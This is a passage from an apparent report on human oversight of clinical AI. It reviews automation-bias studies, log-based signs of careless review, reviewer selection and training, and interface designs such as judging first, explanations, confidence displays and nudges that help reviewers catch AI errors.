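Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It said the process used simple sorting technology, not AI, and applied to common, low-cost procedures. It also said that doctors reviewed the claims after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The difference between refusing care and refusing payment matters, although a patient may still receive a bill. The rest of the reply makes the doctor's role harder to justify. The doctor's signature adds nothing to the software's decision if matching codes needs no judgement, and 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise any judgement that is needed.

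Customers sued Cigna in California later in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The state laws on refusals that have taken effect since then set no minimum review time.

### Signs that reviewers have stopped reading

Most record systems log when a reviewer opens and approves an output, and what she changes. A designer can use these logs to look for careless review long before it becomes as extreme as a batch of 300,000 refusals.

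Reading time is the simplest check on whether a reviewer has read the drafts she approves. At 240 words a minute, a normal adult reading speed, a 120-word draft takes 30 seconds to read. A full review takes longer, because she should also read the patient's message and may need to open the chart. If she approves many such drafts in 15 seconds each, she can't have read them in full.

Another check is whether time and edits increase with difficulty. The table gives invented figures for two doctors who each review 100 drafts.

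| Type of message | Drafts | Time needed to read the draft | Doctor A: average time | Doctor A: drafts edited | Doctor B: average time | Doctor B: drafts edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment or repeat prescription | 60 | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 6 (10%) | 13 seconds | 13 (22%) |
| Test result | 30 | 30 seconds | 50 seconds | 9 (30%) | 14 seconds | 6 (20%) |
| New symptom | 10 | 50 seconds | 150 seconds | 6 (60%) | 15 seconds | 2 (20%) |

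Both doctors edited 21 drafts, so the overall edit rate would make them look equally careful. Doctor A spent 65 minutes and concentrated on the difficult messages. Doctor B spent less than 23 minutes, and her edit rate hardly varied with difficulty. She may be changing greetings and sign-offs in every fifth draft without checking the medical content. To find out, the designer should count edits to the medical content separately from edits to style. The designer also has to rate difficulty using something independent of the reviewer's behaviour, such as the type of message or the number of medicines the patient takes.

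The designer should also plot review time against the number of drafts waiting. If a doctor spends 90 seconds on each draft when five are waiting and 20 seconds when 50 are, the hospital has exceeded its review capacity even though the inbox is empty every evening. Many approvals within a few seconds of each other suggest that someone is signing in batches.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A doctor who saw the patient an hour ago may need only a glance, and one who read the draft in a preview window may appear to approve it instantly. Long times can also mislead, because the clock keeps running if a doctor opens a draft and goes to lunch. Comparing doctors on similar messages over several weeks is better than questioning someone about a single fast approval. If most of the reviewers in a department are too fast, the likely cause is the number of drafts, and the hospital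 should reduce that number or give the reviewers more time.

Logs also can't identify a doctor who reads every word but doesn't notice that the blood thinner is missing. To measure how often she overlooks errors, the hospital has to insert known ones into the material she reviews and count how many she catches.

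## Choosing and training reviewers who can recognise an AI error

A reviewer can read every word of an AI output and still miss an error because she doesn't know enough to recognise it. A hospital can choose reviewers who already know the field, teach its staff more about the field, or teach them how AI systems fail. Several experiments have tested whether knowing the field helps by giving the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience. Experience usually helps, but even experts follow a lot of wrong advice. Researchers know much less about whether understanding how AI systems fail helps.

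### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal scan to a probable cancer. The researchers chose a suggested category for each scan, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which did not exist. Sánchez explains that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

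The second and third columns of the table give the results. The last two show overall accuracy, calculated at the experiment's error rate and at a much lower one. The calculations assume that the error rate would not change how radiologists respond to either right or wrong suggestions.

| Experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | Overall, if 12 in 40 are wrong | Overall, if 1 in 50 is wrong |
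|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 82% |
| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% | 98% |

The three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right, but the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital could easily overlook this advantage if its AI seldom made mistakes. If one suggestion in 50 were wrong, the overall accuracy of the most and least experienced groups would differ by only about three points. But in 1,000 readings, the very experienced group would correctly read about nine of the 20 scans the AI had wrongly labelled, and the inexperienced group about four.

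Even the best group would therefore miss more than half of the AI's errors. All three groups also rejected about a fifth of the AI's correct suggestions. If the AI were right 98% of the time, these rejections would lower accuracy far more than catching its errors would raise it, although a different category doesn't always change a patient's care.

These percentages are unlikely to apply directly to a working clinic. Real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, and radiologists who met so many may have become more suspicious than they would be at work. But the radiologists may also have taken less care, because no patient depended on their readings. The researchers' wrong suggestions may have been easier or harder to spot than a real system's errors. The experiment also compared only readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done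 without any.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

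Experience may protect reviewers less well when the AI misses something than when it marks something falsely. An expert can inspect a false mark and reject it, but she has nothing to inspect when the mark is missing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

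An older result also suggests that skill does not always protect reviewers against a tool's errors. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review, describes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an earlier kind of detection software. With the software, the 44 least skilled readers' detection rate for easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled readers' rate for difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points. The researchers used the same data to decide which readers counted as skilled and which cancers as difficult, so chance may have exaggerated the loss. But the best readers plausibly had the most to lose, because they were the ones who could find difficult cancers unaided.

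### Specialists and other doctors

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

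About 28% of the radiologists got both of the wrongly labelled cases right, and about 28% got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. The remaining doctors in each group got one right, so on average the radiologists correctly diagnosed about half of these cases and the other doctors about 38%. A general medical qualification is therefore not enough to make someone a good reviewer of X-rays, and even radiologists miss many errors.

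Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that someone is unusually easy to mislead. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case wrong, a quarter would get both wrong by chance. Among the other doctors, about 38% would do so by chance. These figures are close to the observed 28% and 42%, so the doctors within each group may have differed much less than their results suggest.

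A doctor's opinion of AI is also a poor basis for choosing reviewers. The radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

### Recognising the problem but choosing the wrong plan

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training to be specialists. Each resident read 15 invented breast-imaging cases, which included a written description of the scan and an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The estimate was badly wrong in half of the 300 readings. For each case, the residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to yearly screening.

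Residents in their first three years chose the right plan in 77% of cases when the estimate was right, but in only 45% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 91% and 89%.

The senior trainees resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, but their task was different. Atman and colleagues gave them the findings in words, so they didn't have to see anything on a scan and only had to know what usually follows from such findings. The wrong estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, which probably made them easier to notice.

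When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents sometimes chose the right category but still followed the AI in their plan. This happened in 19.4% of the readings where they chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, or about 18 of 93. For example, a resident might classify a lump as suspicious and then recommend another scan in a few months because the AI had put the risk at 20%. Atman and colleagues interpret this as residents handing responsibility for the decision to the AI. However, each resident saw only one version of each case, so nobody observed a resident changing her plan. Some would probably have chosen the wrong plan anyway, since junior residents chose the wrong plan 23% of the time even when the estimate was right.

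A hospital should test whether candidates make the right decision for the patient and whether they describe the findings correctly. A candidate's confidence cannot replace either test. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

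### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

Teaching reviewers about AI would be a quick remedy if it worked, because a course takes days, while learning to read mammograms takes years. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan who had taken such a course. Their 20 hours of training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

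Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers left the suggestions unchanged for 22 of the doctors and, for the other 22, inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group anyone was in then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

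The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but the second group received wrong advice on only three. If the advice on the other three helped both groups equally, the wrong advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. The drop was probably larger among participants who read the advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

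Wrong advice still misled these doctors after 20 hours of training. But as Sánchez points out, the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. It also had no group working without advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect good advice helping the first group.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial with a different objection, that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If they are right, the lower scores are not evidence that doctors are especially prone to following machines. Gaube and colleagues' results support them, since the doctors followed bad advice about equally often whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

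This is a good objection to calling the effect automation bias, but it makes little difference to the risk for patients. Doctors usually ask a colleague about only a few cases, after looking at the cases themselves. An AI can advise on every case before the doctor has formed a view, so its errors could mislead her much more often.

Researchers could test whether the source matters by giving doctors the same wrong text and telling them, at random, that it came from ChatGPT or from a colleague. A third group would get no advice. They could test whether training matters by randomly assigning untrained doctors to take the course or not, then giving right advice to half of each group and partly wrong advice to the other half. Qazi and colleagues have in effect measured only the trained half of this second experiment, where doctors scored about 85% with right advice and 73% with partly wrong advice.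 The table shows how invented results for untrained doctors would change the conclusion.

| Untrained doctors, right advice | Untrained doctors, partly wrong advice | Conclusion about the course |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 61% | It halved the loss from wrong advice |
| 85% | 73% | It made no difference |
| 92% | 73% | It made doctors use right advice less well and gave no protection against wrong advice |

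In the third result, the gap between scores with right and wrong advice would be smaller for trained doctors (12 points instead of 19), but only because they did worse with the right advice. This would be easy to misread as a benefit of training, so any test of AI training should report the two scores separately.

### How the operator changes the AI's answer

In ultrasound, the person who reviews the AI's answer often also takes the image it analyses. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) asked eight medical students, three first-year registrars and nine senior registrars to scan the same five patients, each with a lump in the thyroid gland. The operators chose an image, marked the lump and ran software that labelled it as possibly benign or possibly malignant.

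The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and averaged 71%. It correctly labelled the only cancer in 15% of scans and one of the benign lumps in 55%. So two operators could scan the same patient with the same software and get opposite answers. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that the choice of view, the pressure on the probe, the focus and the selected region can all change a model's input.

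The AI's answer clearly depended on the picture, but the experiment gives little evidence that particular operators consistently took better pictures. The software was right for 74% of the students' scans, 60% of the first-year registrars' and 72% of the senior registrars', and chance could explain the differences. Individual operators' scores ranged from 40% to 100%, but with only five patients, that means between two and five right answers. If all 20 operators had been equally likely to get a right answer for any given patient, about one would still have scored 40% and one or two would have scored 100%.

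Experience did seem to affect how people used the answer. After seeing it, operators changed their decision about a biopsy in 11 cases, seven times from right to wrong and four times from wrong to right. Students made seven of the 11 changes and senior registrars made one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 69.8% to 69.3%.

The software predicted whether a lump was cancer, but the operators had to decide whether the patient needed a biopsy. The experts judged that three of the four benign lumps needed one. An operator could therefore see a correct label of "possibly benign" and wrongly decide against a biopsy. To avoid that mistake, she has to know the rules for thyroid biopsies as well as what the software predicts.

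*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan, so nobody knows how often they would follow one. Meanwhile, a hospital can teach operators to check the quality of an image before running the software. It can also teach doctors to check that a question includes the relevant details before they send it to a language model. Asking about ibuprofen without mentioning that the patient takes a blood thinner, for example, makes a dangerous answer more likely.

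### Whether using AI erodes reviewers' skill

Today's experienced reviewers mostly learned to do the work without AI. If regular use of AI weakens their skill, or stops trainees from acquiring it, hospitals will have fewer people who can catch the AI's errors. Suppose a department has ten qualified reviewers, and each year two retire and two trainees normally replace them. If only one trainee a year reached the required standard, the department would have five reviewers after five years.

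The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After their centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Sánchez adds that the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjustment for recorded differences.

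A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, which they performed first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
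|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly found more polyps while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed from its results before it was introduced by more than chance could explain. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the fall in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

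The doctors in Poland were still using AI for other patients when their skill was measured, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That would be little help to a hospital that plans to use AI permanently, because its reviewers, like the doctors in Poland, would still be using it. The researchers in Norway also ignored small polyps, so they could have missed a loss of skill that affected only those.

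Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may get better over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

Training with AI might even improve unaided skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six newly trained doctors performed. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The AI-trained group also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, although many of the times were missing from the records. The AI's frequent prompts may have taught them to look more thoroughly.

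This result is less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients makes it look, because the comparison is between two groups of three doctors. Even if the training had made no difference, the three who trained with AI would have taken the top three places by chance one time in 20.

None of these studies measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes. A doctor might find fewer polyps alone but still notice when the software marks a fold of healthy bowel, or might find as many as before but miss that kind of error. It is therefore too early to say that AI is reducing the supply of good reviewers. A hospital can check for this by having reviewers and trainees handle some cases without AI and tracking their results. This would also give them the practice Bainbridge recommended.

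### What selection and training can achieve

The most useful way to choose reviewers is to give candidates the kind of output they will review and count how many errors they catch. The test should include both false findings and findings the AI missed, with enough correct outputs to identify candidates who reject too many of them. Job titles and years of experience are reasonable criteria for a shortlist, but a senior doctor from another field may know less about the task than a trainee who has just finished the relevant rotation.

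The test also needs enough errors to tell good reviewers from lucky ones. Suppose one candidate catches 80% of errors in the long run and another catches 50%. On a test with two errors, the better candidate would catch both 64% of the time and the weaker one 25% of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 14, the better candidate would pass about 91% of the time and the weaker one about 6%.

A high pass mark means fewer reviewers qualify, and training more people to reach it takes time. The early-stage residents in the breast-imaging experiment were months or years away from the senior residents' level. A hospital should plan for that delay before buying the software.

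Training in AI is quicker than training in the field, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to make up for missing knowledge of the field. AI training can teach staff what question the software answers, what a good input looks like and which cases the software tends to get wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest showing new users a library of selected cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses, though they say the best way to do this is an open question. A hospital that tries it can test staff before and after the course, using different cases of similar difficulty. It should keep the course only if staff catch more errors without rejecting many more correct outputs.

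Neither selection nor training is likely to produce reviewers who catch nearly every AI error. If two people reviewed each output separately, each catching errors at the rate of the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, they would together catch about 70%, provided their misses were unrelated. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because the same wrong suggestion would mislead both. Changing how the AI's answer is presented, for example by asking for the reviewer's own judgement first, may help them catch some of the rest. If too few candidates pass the test, the hospital should use the AI for fewer kinds of case instead of lowering the pass mark, because with a lower pass mark patients would wait for a review that misses most of the AI's errors.

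## Presenting the AI's answer so that the reviewer checks it

Even well-chosen reviewers miss many of an AI's errors, and the number they miss can depend on how the software presents the AI's answer. A designer has to decide whether to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's, whether to explain the AI's answer, whether to show how uncertain it is, and whether to prompt the reviewer to check it. Each of these steps can lengthen the review. To compare how much time they add, suppose a review normally takes six minutes, so a reviewer with no other work can do 80 in an eight-hour shift.

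### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she has to record her own answer before seeing the AI's, any disagreement between the two gives her a reason to look again. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for any procedure that makes a reviewer think before accepting an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argued that people form a general view of how good an AI is and follow or ignore it on that basis, rarely weighing each suggestion on its merits. The researchers tested three ways of interrupting this habit in an experiment with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

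One forcing design asked participants to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table compares these three designs, taken together, with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Design | Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient overall |
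|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants did much better on those questions without any AI. Forcing made almost no difference overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the published averages imply that on the rest, participants picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it.

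The experiment found no detectable difference among the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that judging first works better than a short wait. Participants who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which suggests that a hospital shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which they prefer.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested judging before seeing the AI's answer on a medical task, with an AI that got worse as the task went on. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with the sound wave shown on screen. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right for 90%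 of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The second group's initial judgements, made without the AI, did not become significantly less accurate. These participants could still do the task, but they changed correct answers after the AI contradicted them.

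The group that judged first scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. There were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so its answer contradicted every correct first judgement and matched every incorrect one. Participants who treated it as a second opinion would therefore have been reassured only when they were wrong.

There is only weak evidence that judging first made things worse. The two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. But the published spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap in the last block from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The safer conclusion is that judging first did not help.

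In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed. So they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the AI's wrong answers. The mismatch is unlikely to have made the sounds much harder to classify, because participants who judged first saw the same mismatched pictures and their unaided accuracy held steady. But it may have made them less sure of themselves and more willing to defer to the AI.

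Six participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that judged first, participants' confidence in their unaided judgement had fallen by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth.

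In the first block, participants scored 81% and the AI scored 90%, so they failed the AI-alone standard. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline, so they failed the human-alone standard.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most likely reason is that the AI's answers were easier to check in the meal experiment. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. If the list left out the rice, a participant could see the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a heart murmur can only listen again, which repeats the task that produced the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer oneself.

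The AIs also failed in different ways. The meal AI was wrong a quarter of the time throughout. The heart-sound AI was right nine times in ten at first, which supported its advertised accuracy, and participants then had to notice that its performance had changed. Judging first could still help with an AI that makes occasional errors at a steady rate.

The experiments also made different comparisons. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three designs, only one of which asked for a judgement first. The heart-sound experiment had only 24 people in each group. But *AI Watchdog* cites another negative result, from an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

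In both experiments, even with cognitive forcing, people who saw wrong advice did worse than people working without the AI.

### The time cost of a first reading

If an independent first reading adds four minutes to a six-minute review, a reviewer can complete 48 reviews in an eight-hour shift instead of 80. Outputs also wait longer for review. The table shows these waits, calculated with the queue formula for a single reviewer and assuming that 40 outputs arrive during the shift.

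| Change to the review | Minutes per review | Reviews possible in a shift | Mean wait with 40 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 80 | 6 minutes |
| 30-second delay before the AI's answer | 6.5 | 73 | 8 minutes |
| Review takes 15% longer | 6.9 | 69 | 9 minutes |
| Full first reading | 10 | 48 | 50 minutes |

The four minutes are an assumption, and the one direct measurement is lower. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 designed to discuss its reasoning. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first took an average of 631 seconds a case. Those who answered first took 57 seconds (9%) longer, or 92 seconds (15%) longer among doctors who followed the instructions. But every doctor in the trial had to write out diagnoses, evidence and next steps. Answering first would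 add much more work for a reviewer who normally just reads the AI's answer and clicks "approve".

The extra time did not lead to better answers in this trial. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they judged first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. However, the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial measured how well doctors used a good AI and did not test whether judging first helps them catch a bad answer.

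The trial also found that the AI was more likely to repeat a doctor's diagnoses if it saw them before answering. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered without seeing them. An AI that repeats the reviewer's view is unlikely to help her find her own mistake, so the software should finish its answer before it receives hers and show it only after she has given her own.

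A hospital could limit the extra time by asking for a first reading only where a mistake would be especially harmful. If 20 outputs in a shift need one, they take 200 minutes, and the remaining 280 minutes allow 46 ordinary reviews, for a total of 66. Schlicker and colleagues point out that independent judgements may also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which could justify some of the time even if the reviewers catch no more errors that day.

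### Adding an explanation

An explanation is supposed to let the reviewer reject an answer that is based on bad reasoning. The FDA's test for decision-support software relies on this idea.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI's predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured areas on the X-ray marking what had influenced the AI.

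Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each kind of advice.

| AI advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost to biased advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

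The explanations failed even when they revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. On one X-ray, the explanation coloured the bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who did not have it. To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to know what the colours meant and realise that bone density was a bad reason to diagnose a lung infection.

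Coloured areas may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with an explanation added. The second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

Written explanations from language models may work differently. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiology readers did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed possible diagnoses, even though doctors are used to such lists. Step-by-step reasoning may give readers specific claims to check against the scan, such as the position of a shadow.

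A hospital should be wary of studies that test explanations only on correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so an explanation that only made people more willing to agree would also have improved accuracy.

An explanation also takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word explanation takes 30 seconds, which reduces the 80 reviews in a shift to 73 unless the explanation saves time elsewhere. It is most likely to save time if it leads the reviewer to something she can check quickly. A sepsis alert that gives the latest lactate result, with a link to the laboratory report, is easier to check than one that lists "laboratory values" as a contributing factor.

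### Showing how sure the AI is

A reviewer can't give every output her full attention, so it would help to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Software can show a confidence figure, but the figure is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Suppose that 8 of the 80 outputs in an eight-hour shift are wrong, and that a reviewer who spends six minutes on each output catches half of the errors, or four. Now suppose the software marks 20 outputs as uncertain, and she spends 12 minutes on each of those and four minutes on each of the rest, which takes the same total time. Assume that she catches 80% of errors in the longer reviews and 30% in the shorter ones. If six of the eight errors are among the marked outputs, she catches 5.4 errors on average. If the marks are no better than chance, only two errors will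 be among the marked outputs on average, and she will catch 3.4, fewer than the four she caught without the marks.

This calculation also assumes that reviewers respond to the marks, but participants in the meal experiment apparently did not. One of the immediate designs showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure of its suggestion, and participants did no better with it than with an explanation alone. They may have had little incentive to slow down, but busy clinicians may have even less.

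Confidence figures are least dependable when the system has malfunctioned, because the fault may affect the figure as well as the answer. An AI that misses heart murmurs because of a faulty microphone could report a normal heartbeat with high confidence.

### Prompting a check at the right moment

An on-screen warning succeeded most clearly in a randomised trial of a nudge, a small change in presentation that leaves the choice to the user. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors with AI training to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

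One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each case. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial by the same research group, partly wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge might recover about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

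The nudge takes very little of the reviewer's time, because she can glance at a light in a second or two and spends longer only on the cases that seem to need it. Sessions were planned to last about 75 minutes for both groups.

The benefit will probably be smaller in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, and a language model may detect a planted error more easily than one it would make itself. One of the three models that set the light was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model that gave the advice. If all three make the same mistake, the light could turn green for a dangerous recommendation. A hospital should therefore test the light on errors the AI has made.

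The 7.6-point difference is also an average over all six cases, so it alone doesn't show how much came from catching errors and how much from using good advice better. The same doctors saw both the light and the accuracy figure, so the difference can't separate their effects. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with the nudge would meet the human-alone standard. So far, the trial has appeared only as a preprint, without formal peer review.

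Other features of the screen can discourage checking. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites evidence that automation bias is worse when an interface encourages users to accept an answer by default, without giving a reason or checking it independently. A designer can easily remove a preselected "accept" button, but requiring a written reason for every acceptance takes reviewers' time. At 20 seconds each, written reasons would reduce the 80 reviews to 75, and reviewers could soon start pasting in the same sentence.

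A better question might be what made the reviewer change her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents read mammograms before seeing the AI's answer. Some changed their classification because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, while others trusted it more than themselves. When a reviewer switches to the AI's answer, the screen could ask her to mark the finding that persuaded her. This would add little work because she would answer only when she switched, but the study did not test such a prompt.

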